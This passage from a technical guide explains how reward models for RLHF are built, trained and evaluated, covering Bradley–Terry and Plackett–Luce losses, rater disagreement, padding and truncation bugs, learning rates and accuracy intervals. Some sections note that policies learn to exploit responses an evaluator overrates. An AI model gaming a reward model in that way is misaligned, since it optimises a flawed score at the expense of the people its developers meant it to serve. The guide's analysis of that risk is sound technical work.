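\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(c,r)}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\bigr)
$$

The loss is summed over every pair in a ranking of K responses, then divided by the number of pairs. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses and 36 pairs would count six times as much as one with four responses and six pairs. Keeping all the pairs from a ranking in a single update also reduces overfitting, which Ouyang and colleagues ran into when they shuffled the pairs into the dataset separately. For some prompts in Llama 3's data, annotators edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave a three-response ranking of edited, chosen, rejected.

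The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the ranking as a whole. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$
P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}
$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first choice has probability 0.665 and the second 0.731, so the full ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The loss is the negative logarithm of that, 0.72. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert cites Starling, an early family of open models, as an example of its use, and adds that none of the many modified losses has become standard.

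A more drastic simplification is to ignore the pairing. Sun and colleagues treat every response as a separate example labelled "won" or "lost" and train an ordinary classifier:

$$
\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c)\bigr)-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(r(x,y_r))\bigr)
$$

The number that goes into σ then serves as the score. Here the level of the scores does matter. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 have a loss of 1.18, and shifting them to 0.4 and −0.4 lowers it to 1.03, because the loser should score below zero. Any standard classification method will work, including decision trees. The weakness is that a response's label depends on its opponent, so a good response compared with an excellent one is labeled a loser. With random opponents this evens out, and the score reflects how often a response would win a random comparison. It would not even out if, for example, a stronger model had written both responses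 to the hard prompts.

### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend the classifier with a general argument. Developers use a reward model to find better responses, so the scores only have to put responses in the right order. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned score, the requirement for any two responses is

$$
\bigl(\hat r_1-\hat r_2\bigr)\bigl(r_1-r_2\bigr)>0
$$

This holds whenever the learned score is an increasing function of the true reward, even if the gaps between scores differ from the gaps between true rewards. The Bradley–Terry model is meant to estimate the actual probability of each choice, which is harder and, on this view, unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested Bradley–Terry and classification in more than 12,000 training runs, across six base models and several levels of label noise, and found classification an effective alternative.

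Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, since the top response stays on top however the scores are stretched. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the gaps between scores matter too. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^{r/β}, where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often and β is 1. If their scores differ by 1, the best policy chooses the higher-scoring one 73% of the times it writes either; if they differ by 3, it does so 95% of the time. The spread of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns.

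Their argument includes a theorem that a scorer which agrees with noisy labels will also mostly agree with the true order. But the theorem guarantees that more than half of all pairs are in the right order only if the scorer matches over 98% of the labels, and raters match each other only about three times in four. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether scorers trained on ordinary data get the order right. The argument also assumes that a true order exists, which is doubtful when people disagree.

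### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses to one prompt A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If labels are unlimited and every pair is equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 0.62, A 0.31 and C −0.93.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Probability from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
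| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The scorer puts B first, although most people prefer A to B. The fitted order agrees with 40%, 60% and 100% of the labels on the three pairs, or 66.7% overall, while the order A, B, C would agree with 73.3%. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't always maximise pairwise accuracy, even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the complete rankings also puts B first.

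Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what the fitted order will be in general. At the minimum, the gradient for each response's score is zero, which (leaving out the small penalty) means that its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$
\sum_b \sigma(\hat r_a-\hat r_b)=\sum_b P(a\succ b)
$$

Both sums run over all the responses, and each response counts as half a win against itself. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response has a higher score exactly when its average win rate is higher. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. B wins 40% of comparisons with A and 100% with C, for an average of 70%. A averages 60% and C averages 20%.

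A response's average depends on which responses it is compared with. If the same raters compared B with C less than a third as often as they compared each of the other pairs, their labels would produce a scorer that puts A first. So the order of the scores can depend on which responses the developers happened to sample, and collecting more labels in the same proportions won't change it.

Raters can also exploit the Borda count. If the 60% falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so their favourite, A, would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. Such misreporting seems unlikely from paid contractors, but more likely when a company learns from its customers' votes.

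Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not part of the scorer's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions the rater followed. If hidden context only adds the same kind of noise to every response, the fitted order is still the order of average benefit, so evenly spread carelessness does not distort the final ranking. The ranking can go wrong when some people have much more at stake than others. The paper imagines a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Mentioning the grant helps a few users greatly and bores the rest slightly. A response that mentions it is better on average but loses most comparisons, so the scorer learns to give it a lower score. No method can always avoid this from comparisons alone, because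 a comparison does not record how much each rater cares.

They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then gave the scorers pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into helping with something harmful, and counted how often a scorer rated the harmful response higher.

| Scorer | Trained on | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
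|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness pairs | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness pairs | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, cautious reading | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, a scorer that outputs a spread of possible scores for each response. In the simpler of two versions, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss for a pair is

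$$
-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2+s_r^2}}\right)
$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread signals that hidden context affects the response. The share of variation that the text itself explained was 0.89 for helpfulness pairs and 0.77 for harmlessness pairs, but 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the clash without knowing which pairs came from which task. The table shows the other version, which spreads probability over a row of fixed score values, with each response judged by a value near the bottom of its spread. The improvement comes from that caution. With ordinary averages, both versions preferred harmful responses more often than the single-score model did. The caution cost this version no accuracy on helpfulness pairs, which was 66.2% either way, but it cost the simpler version two points.

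If developers know the hidden context, it is simpler to separate the data, as Meta did with its two reward models. Otherwise, pairs may not contain enough information to find it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites a proof that types of rater cannot be identified from pairwise labels, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, if every pair among A, B and C splits evenly, half the raters could rank them A, B, C and half the reverse, or half could rank them B, A, C and half the reverse. Anonymous pairs would look the same in both cases, but full rankings would differ. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that DPO usually also assumes uniform raters, so skipping the reward model does not avoid the problem.

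Another solution is to use ratings, which record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two approaches on HelpSteer2, whose responses have both ratings and preferences. Scorers trained on ratings did better by a large margin across many base models, though part of the gain may come from extra data, because the preference version leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart. People also apply rating scales inconsistently, which is why researchers turned to comparisons in the first place.

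### Comparing two responses directly

Giving each answer a single score limits which preference rates a model can fit. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so the odds of A over C must be 3.5, or 78%. The model cannot fit any other figure exactly, even if everyone's preferences follow the order A, B, C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that a scalar reward fits the choice rates exactly only if the log odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. Raters who study some pairs more closely than others will usually break this condition, and the best fit can then reverse the order they would have given on reflection. Meeting the condition does not prove that the ratings track quality, because a steady habit of favouring concise answers or familiar formats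 also fits a scalar score perfectly.

The clearest failure is a cycle, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. One person can have such preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons, and a group can have them even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred in every pair.

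A general preference model avoids this by taking both responses and returning the probability that the first is better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which a network turns each response into a list of numbers, v, and combines two lists so that swapping the responses flips the sign. With two numbers per response, the formula is

$$
P(y\succ y')=\sigma\bigl(v_1v_2'-v_2v_1'\bigr)
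$$

The scalar model is the special case where the second number is always 1, because the part in brackets then becomes v₁ − v₁′, the difference between two scores. If the three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, they form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.70.

Training a policy against such a model requires a different goal, because a cycle has no best response. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the preference probabilities as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle above, that policy gives each of the three responses equally often. The method also monitors training for drift and adjusts it to suppress gaming of the preference model.

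That precaution looks sensible in light of an argument published in October 2026. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, suggest that general preference models may be easier to game than scalar ones. They consider K responses to one prompt, with n labels for each pair, in a case where true scores do exist. One method estimates each pair's preference rate from that pair's labels alone. The other computes a score for each response from all of its K − 1 comparisons and derives the preference rates from the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

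$$
\sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(K(K-1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}\ \text{ for separate pairs},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}\ \text{ for scores}
$$

The first bound is larger by a factor that grows like the square root of K. For 100 responses with 100 labels per pair, at 95% confidence, the first bound is 0.25 and the second is 0.04. Training moves a policy toward responses that the evaluator overrates, so larger evaluator errors give it more opportunity to learn those responses.

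Formenti and colleagues call this a heuristic argument, and it has two limits. First, real preference models don't learn each pair separately. Their networks share what they learn across responses, much as scalar scorers do, so the true gap is probably smaller. Second, the example assumes that a scalar score is correct. When it isn't, pooling the data creates an error that more labels cannot remove. In the 60–40 case, the fitted scores give A a 42% chance of being preferred to B however many labels there are, while an estimate from 100 labels on that pair alone would usually fall within ten points of the true 60%. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, though, and with so little data, the scalar model's pooling probably helps more than the ability to represent cycles.

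## Building and training the scorer

For each token of a text, a language model's layers compute a list of numbers called the hidden state, which depends on that token and all the tokens before it. The output layer normally turns the last hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers set the odds for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and put a single linear unit in its place:

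$$
r_\theta(x,y)=w\cdot h_T+b
$$

Here h_T is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response together, w is a list of weights as long as h_T, and b is a constant. The new unit uses the last token because earlier hidden states can't reflect the tokens that follow them. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the unit adds only about 4,000 weights. Training usually changes the whole network along with the new unit.

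The weights in w start out random. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work and recorded every implementation choice. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1), where d is the length of the hidden state. This gives the first scores roughly the same small spread in wide and narrow networks.

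Huang and colleagues also tested whether a separate scoring unit improves accuracy by comparing a reward model with DPO. DPO implies a score for each response, based on how much more probable the response has become than under the reference model. When both were trained on the same data in the same order, DPO's implied scores ranked held-out pairs less accurately at all three network sizes. One suspected reason is that a reward model's linear unit can change a score easily, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens.

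### Reading the score at the right token

The linear unit can produce a number at any token, but training applies the loss only at the last one, normally a special token that marks the end of the text. Huang and colleagues printed the outputs for a summary that ended "leave me alone?":

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

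Only 0.65 is a score. Code that reads one token too early gets 0.24, and nothing crashes to reveal the mistake.

Padding often causes the score to be read from the wrong token. Texts in a batch differ in length, so the software fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. Huang and colleagues find the end of a response by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one. Many developers also use the end-of-text token for padding, which makes this search stop at the real end-of-text token and step back to the token before it. Developers can avoid the problem by using a separate padding token or by counting the real tokens with a mask, as the code in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does, provided the mask counts the end-of-text token as real.

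The code must also account for which side the padding is on. The loading example in OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, the manual of an open training library, pads on the left and reads the last position. With padding on the right, the same code would read a padding token. If the code handles both sides correctly, the choice makes almost no difference. Huang and colleagues measured an average change of 0.0005 in their largest scorer.

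Truncation can remove the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues shortened long Reddit posts at a paragraph break and left the summaries whole. TRL, Hugging Face's open training library, drops a pair if either text exceeds a limit, which its documentation lists as 1,024 tokens by default. Dropping pairs is safer than truncating them, but it can remove most of the long answers from a dataset, so the scorer has to judge long responses after training on few of them. OpenRLHF's example sets the limit at 8,192 tokens.

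The same problem arises when the scorer is in use, because developers cap the length of the policy's responses, so some are cut off. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that unfinished responses get unpredictable scores, and recommends scoring only finished ones and penalizing the rest. Huang and colleagues give unfinished responses a fixed −1, which works only if finished ones usually score higher. The scorer behind Rufus-Air gave even the chosen responses in HH-RLHF an average of −4.23, so with that scorer a −1 would reward the policy for never finishing. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an NVIDIA report on training reasoning models, describes passing unfinished responses to the scorer anyway because they typically get low scores, but this relies on how the scorer treats a kind of text it never trained on.

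Chat models also wrap each turn of a conversation in markers, following a template. The scorer must be used with the template it was trained on, even if the policy has a different one. For Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA removes the policy's reasoning, joins the final answer to the question and applies the scorer's own template. Spacing matters too, because moving a space can change how the text splits into tokens. Huang and colleagues end the prompt without a space and begin the response with one.

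One of NVIDIA's comparisons suggests that the format can matter a lot. Qwen3-14B can either reason in writing before it answers or answer directly. As the starting point for a scorer, it reached 91.7% on RewardBench with the reasoning mode off and 46.4% with it on. With reasoning on, the scorer got only 29% of the ordinary chat pairs right, where guessing would get about 50%, so it systematically preferred the worse answer. NVIDIA suspected that its preference data did not suit the reasoning mode but did not isolate the cause.

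### The training loop

With the pairs formatted, the loop itself is short:

```
for each batch of prompts:
    for each prompt x in the batch:
        for each response y to x:
            score[y] = network(x followed by y)
        for each pair (c, r) of responses to x:
            pair_loss[c, r] = -log(sigmoid(score[c] - score[r]))
        prompt_loss[x] = average of the pair losses for x
    loss = average of the prompt losses
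    compute the gradient of the loss
    move all weights a small step against the gradient
```

Most datasets have two responses per prompt, so the inner loops handle a single pair. With rankings, the average gives each prompt equal weight. Keeping a prompt's pairs in one batch prevents the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues ran into. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. If those pairs were scattered over different batches, one pass through the data would update the network on the same text eight times, which is close to training for eight passes. Grouping the pairs also takes less compute, because the network scores nine responses instead of 72.

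Two smaller settings, dropout and number format, affect how exact the scores are. Developers usually switch off dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training. TRL does so by default, as does the library that Ai2's *Reward Modeling (RM)* documents. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 9.60 and 9.61 can round to the same value. OpenRLHF offers a 32-bit loss calculation for runs that are unstable in 16 bits.

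### Starting model, data and size

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 scorers, varying the starting model, the data and the settings, and tested them on their own benchmark. On most questions, a scorer has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gets about 25%. The two data sources were the Tulu mixture, 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture, 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. Tulu 3 is also the name of a family of models that Ai2 built on the Llama 3.1 base model; its SFT version has only had supervised fine-tuning.

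| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both | Mathematics, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | – | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | – | – | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 | 69.9 |

The scorer usually starts from the supervised model that will become the policy. These results suggest starting from a model that has had more training. Using Llama 8B Instruct instead of the Llama base model raised the average score by 7.9 points, more than twice the gain from then moving to the 70-billion-parameter version. The choice depends on the policy as well as on test scores, since Malik and colleagues got better results in reinforcement learning when the scorer and the policy came from the same line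 of models.

The starting model seems to matter most in mathematics, but the size of its effect depends on the training data. Malik and colleagues conclude that the starting model overwhelmingly determines results in mathematics, where Qwen models are strong themselves. When trained on both data sources, even the scorer built on the Qwen base model beat every scorer built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama or Tulu model. With the Tulu data alone, however, Qwen Instruct scored 64.5 and Llama Instruct 63.9, a difference of one prompt out of 183. Qwen's lead over the 70-billion-parameter scorer is three prompts.

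Training on both data sources together gave a higher average score than training on either alone, for every starting model tested all three ways. This is mostly because the sources have different strengths. For Tulu 3 8B SFT, training on the Tulu data gave 74.3 on factual accuracy and 71.3 on staying on topic, while the Skywork data gave 62.9 and 93.7. The combination gave 73.3 and 88.9, close to the better source on each. The combined set's larger size probably accounts for part of the gain, since training on samples of the two sources gave worse results than using them in full.

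A scorer also inherits a slight bias toward responses from its starting model's family. Malik and colleagues had scorers rank responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Scorers built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu models each ranked responses from their own family slightly higher than the other scorers did, regardless of their training data. A developer who uses such a scorer to compare models from different families would give one family a small advantage.

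Scorers range from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, and larger ones are generally more accurate. Huang and colleagues measured accuracies of 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% on held-out summaries for scorers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. NVIDIA compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5 for Nemotron-Cascade, and the RewardBench score rose from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 95.2 at 72 billion. The smaller scorers also gave more weight to style than to overall quality, which the three-point difference in accuracy doesn't show.

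NVIDIA also tried starting from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on 15 million preference examples. WorldPM was ahead early in training, but the ordinary Qwen model caught up and finished slightly higher, at 95.2 against 94.1. Extra preference training may therefore be more useful to a developer with few comparison pairs than to one with NVIDIA's 82,000.

### Learning rate and number of passes

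The learning rate sets the size of each step against the gradient. Published recipes mostly use a learning rate of a few millionths and a single pass over the data, which is very different from TRL's defaults.

| Source | Learning rate | Pairs per batch | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 0.000002 | 256 | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.000003 | 64 | 1 |
| OpenRLHF, example | 0.000009 | 256 | 1 |
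| TRL, defaults | 0.0001 | 8 per processor | 3 |

Training is limited to one pass over the data because longer training has led to overfitting. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, uses one pass for this reason, and NVIDIA tried longer training for Nemotron-Cascade but got the best results from one pass. Memorisation is a particular risk with preference data, because a network that recognises a pair can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two scores, even where the label is wrong.

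Malik and colleagues tested the rule directly. These are the average scores of scorers that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained on the Tulu data:

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

At the two lower learning rates, a second pass added about three points and a third added nothing. At the highest rate, every extra pass made results worse. The number of passes and the learning rate therefore have to be chosen together, since small steps may leave the network undertrained after one pass. In other runs, a second pass added only 1.1 points with the Skywork data and 0.3 with a Qwen starting model. Both gains could be due to chance, because runs with identical listed settings differed by about a point.

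Malik and colleagues also report the best scorer for each of eighteen combinations of starting model and data, and eight of these were trained for two passes. Most of their experiments tried both one and two passes, so about half of the best scorers would have had two even if the second pass made no difference. The count is therefore good evidence that a second pass is usually harmless, but not that it helps.

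TRL defaults to three passes over the data and a learning rate five times the one that did harm here. The library's introductory example trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and small networks often tolerate larger steps. For a scorer with several billion parameters, developers should probably set both values themselves. An exception is adapters, which are small added matrices that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. The TRL documentation suggests a rate of about 0.001 for them. It also tells developers to list the scoring unit among the parts to train and save, because otherwise it may not train properly.

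### The log of a healthy run

During training, developers should record the loss, the pairwise accuracy, the mean margin, and the mean and standard deviation of the scores. TRL logs all of these except the standard deviation, which takes an extra line of code, and it also logs the lowest and highest scores. By default, it averages each figure over ten steps, which helps because accuracy on a single batch of 64 pairs can easily be off by six percentage points.

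The invented log below is for an 8-billion-parameter scorer trained for one pass over 40,000 pairs in batches of 64, which takes 625 steps. The learning rate rises to 0.000003 over the first 30 steps and then falls gradually to zero. The last column is measured on 2,000 held-out pairs.

| Step | Loss | Accuracy | Mean margin | Mean score | Spread | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
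| 10 | 0.70 | 51% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4% |
| 50 | 0.67 | 58% | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 57.6% |
| 150 | 0.61 | 67% | 0.48 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 66.3% |
| 300 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.74 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 69.5% |
| 620 | 0.56 | 72% | 0.93 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 71.2% |

At step 10 the scorer still performs at about chance. The loss is slightly above 0.693, the value for equal scores, because the random unit produces small margins in both directions, and the wrong ones raise the loss more than the right ones lower it.

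By step 50, accuracy has clearly risen but the loss has hardly changed. The scorer ranks more pairs correctly, though by margins too small to affect the loss much.

By step 150, the fastest learning is over. The margin and the spread have grown together, as expected when the network is separating good responses from bad ones.

At step 300 progress is slowing, and the mean score has drifted down to −0.6. This drift is harmless because the loss doesn't constrain the average score. Huang and colleagues trained their 2.8-billion-parameter scorer four times with different random seeds, and its mean score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of scores within each run was much steadier, at 1.4 ± 0.2.

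At step 620 the learning rate is almost zero and the figures have levelled off. Training and held-out accuracy are still close, which is normal in a first pass because the software measures accuracy on each batch before the network trains on it. In a second pass the network has already trained on every pair, so training accuracy can jump without real improvement, and only held-out accuracy is still reliable.

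A log like this can't show that labels are reversed throughout the dataset, because the held-out pairs would be reversed too. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some scorers on reversed preferences, and the worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below what guessing would score.

### Preparing the score for use

Training doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, so developers usually shift them before use. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to zero. Huang and colleagues did the same by scoring all the reference summaries and adjusting the constant b by the mean score. TRL can instead centre the scores during training with an optional penalty, which is off by default and has a recommended weight of 0.01.

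A single shift makes fixed penalties easier to choose, but the zero level is still arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, notes. For Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA deals with this by sampling a group of G responses to each prompt and using

$$
\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

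Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns scores of 1.8, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 into 1.42, 0.31, −0.43 and −1.30. But the division also turns scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 into 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference that may be pure noise affects the policy as strongly as a real one.

Scaling the scores matters even without groups. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) normalises its scores to keep training stable under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Scale also changes how strongly the KL penalty acts, because dividing every score by s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty's weight β by s. The average spread in Huang and colleagues' scorers was 1.36 at 2.8 billion parameters and 1.91 at 6.9 billion, so with the same β, the penalty is about 40% stronger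 relative to the spread for the smaller scorer than for the larger one.

Developers also have to rescale the score when they combine it with other rewards. To train models to follow exact instructions, NVIDIA used a program that checks whether a response meets every constraint. A response that fails gets 0, however high its score, and one that passes gets 1 plus the sigmoid of its normalised score, which keeps the scorer's contribution between 0 and 1. An average response that passes therefore gets 1.5, and the best of the four responses above would get 1.81 if it passed.

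## Checking that preferred answers score higher

A scorer that trained well can still give wrong scores if the code that loads it has a bug. Developers should check the saved model with the same code that will later score the policy's responses. The check starts with pairs that any working scorer should rank correctly, then moves to pairs that were not in the training data.

The first check uses a dozen hand-written pairs with an obvious winner, such as the two summaries of the car post, a right sum and a wrong one, or an answer to the question and an answer to a different question. Guessing gets 11 or more right only 0.3% of the time. A scorer that gets about half right probably has random weights in its scoring unit or the wrong chat template, or the code reads its score from the wrong token. If it gets nearly all of them wrong, someone has probably swapped the chosen and rejected responses.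 Developers can also score each response twice, once alone and once in a batch with a much longer text. If the two scores differ by more than rounding, the code is handling padding incorrectly.

Getting one pair in a dozen wrong doesn't prove that a scorer is broken. Bai and colleagues tested their scorers on a hand-written pair about how US presidential elections work. The better response was an admission of ignorance, and the worse one was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The scorers gave the worse one a much higher score, possibly because they had been trained only on text written by models. Pairs like that are worth testing later, but the first dozen should be straightforward.

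The next check scores a few hundred training pairs. Accuracy on these should be at least as high as at the end of the training log. If the log ended at 72% and the saved model gets 50%, something went wrong in saving or loading, such as an adapter saved without its scoring unit. High accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of quality, because the network has already trained on their labels. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) measures this effect by training scorers on many subsets of one dataset, with each pair included in 20 of the subsets and held out of the others. For the vast majority of pairs, scorers that had trained on the pair ranked it correctly more often than scorers that had not. Scorers also got most pairs right without training on them, so large gains from memorising were rare.

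Held-out pairs test whether the scorer works on new prompts. *Llama 2* describes setting aside 1,000 pairs from each batch of new comparisons. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, held out 5,000 pairs to test a scorer trained on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses. If a scientist rated hypothesis A above B and B above C, the test included the pairs A–B and B–C but not A–C, which the other two imply.

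If developers also use the held-out pairs to choose a learning rate or a saved version, the chosen model's accuracy on those pairs will be partly luck, so they need another untouched set to measure its final accuracy. When the same people label the training and held-out pairs, the check can't reveal mistakes those people share. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, calls this kind of evaluation perilous, since it shows only that the model fits the labels, not that the labels capture what the developers want.

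### Pairwise accuracy and its uncertainty

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, with ties counted as half. For n pairs with margins Δ₁ to Δₙ, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it in this way:

$$
\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i>0]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i=0]\Bigr)
$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. If ties count as half, a scorer that gives every answer the same score gets 50%, the same as guessing. Some papers, including *Elephant in the Room* by Liu and colleagues, count ties as wrong, so the same scorer gets 0%. The choice matters when scores are in a 16-bit format and ties are common. If 4% of pairs are tied, the two definitions differ by two percentage points.

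Suppose a scorer ranks 360 of 500 held-out pairs correctly, or 72%. The standard error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.72\times0.28}{500}}\approx 0.020
$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the accuracy is 72%, give or take about 4 points. With 100 pairs it would be 9 points, and with 2,000 pairs 2 points.

The interval is wider if pairs share prompts, because a scorer that misreads a prompt tends to get several of its pairs wrong together. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of

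$$
\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}
$$

If the 500 pairs come from 100 prompts with five pairs each, and ρ is 0.3, the margin of error grows from 4 points to almost 6. Developers rarely know ρ, but they can get the interval by resampling. They draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keep all the pairs for each prompt drawn, and compute the accuracy. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the accuracies as the interval.

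In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used this kind of resampling to test AI systems that review scientific papers. They matched strong papers with weak ones and counted a system as correct on a pair if it made more comments on the weak paper. Each paper appeared in many pairs, so they resampled papers instead of pairs. The best system's accuracy was 83%, with an interval from 73% to 91%.

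Comparing two scorers on the same pairs requires a different calculation, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the first gets 360 of 500 pairs right and the second gets 370. If only the first is right on 40 pairs and only the second is right on 50, the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, too small a difference to conclude that the second scorer is better.

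None of these intervals account for the randomness of training. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scorers that also take in simulated eye-tracking data, and repeated each setup with six random seeds. In one setup, accuracy averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points across seeds, so a single run could easily have given 65% or 74%. Their dataset had only about 8,000 samples, and larger ones probably give steadier results.

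### The ceiling set by label noise

Some labels are wrong, and a scorer that always picked the truly better response would disagree with every one of them. To see how much this matters, suppose that each label is right with probability q and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

$$
a=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}
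$$

Raters agree on about three pairs in four. If a is 73%, q is about 0.84, and a perfect scorer would reach only 84%.

The same reasoning converts a measured accuracy into agreement with the true preference. A scorer that picks the truly better response with probability t matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. Its measured accuracy m is therefore

$$
m=tq+(1-t)(1-q),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t=\frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}
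$$

With m at 72% and q at 0.84, t is about 82%. The correction also widens the uncertainty from 4 points to about 6. The agreement rate is also an estimate. Ouyang and colleagues cite 73 ± 4% agreement between researchers in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues. A rate of 69% would put t at 86%, and a rate of 77% would put it at 80%.

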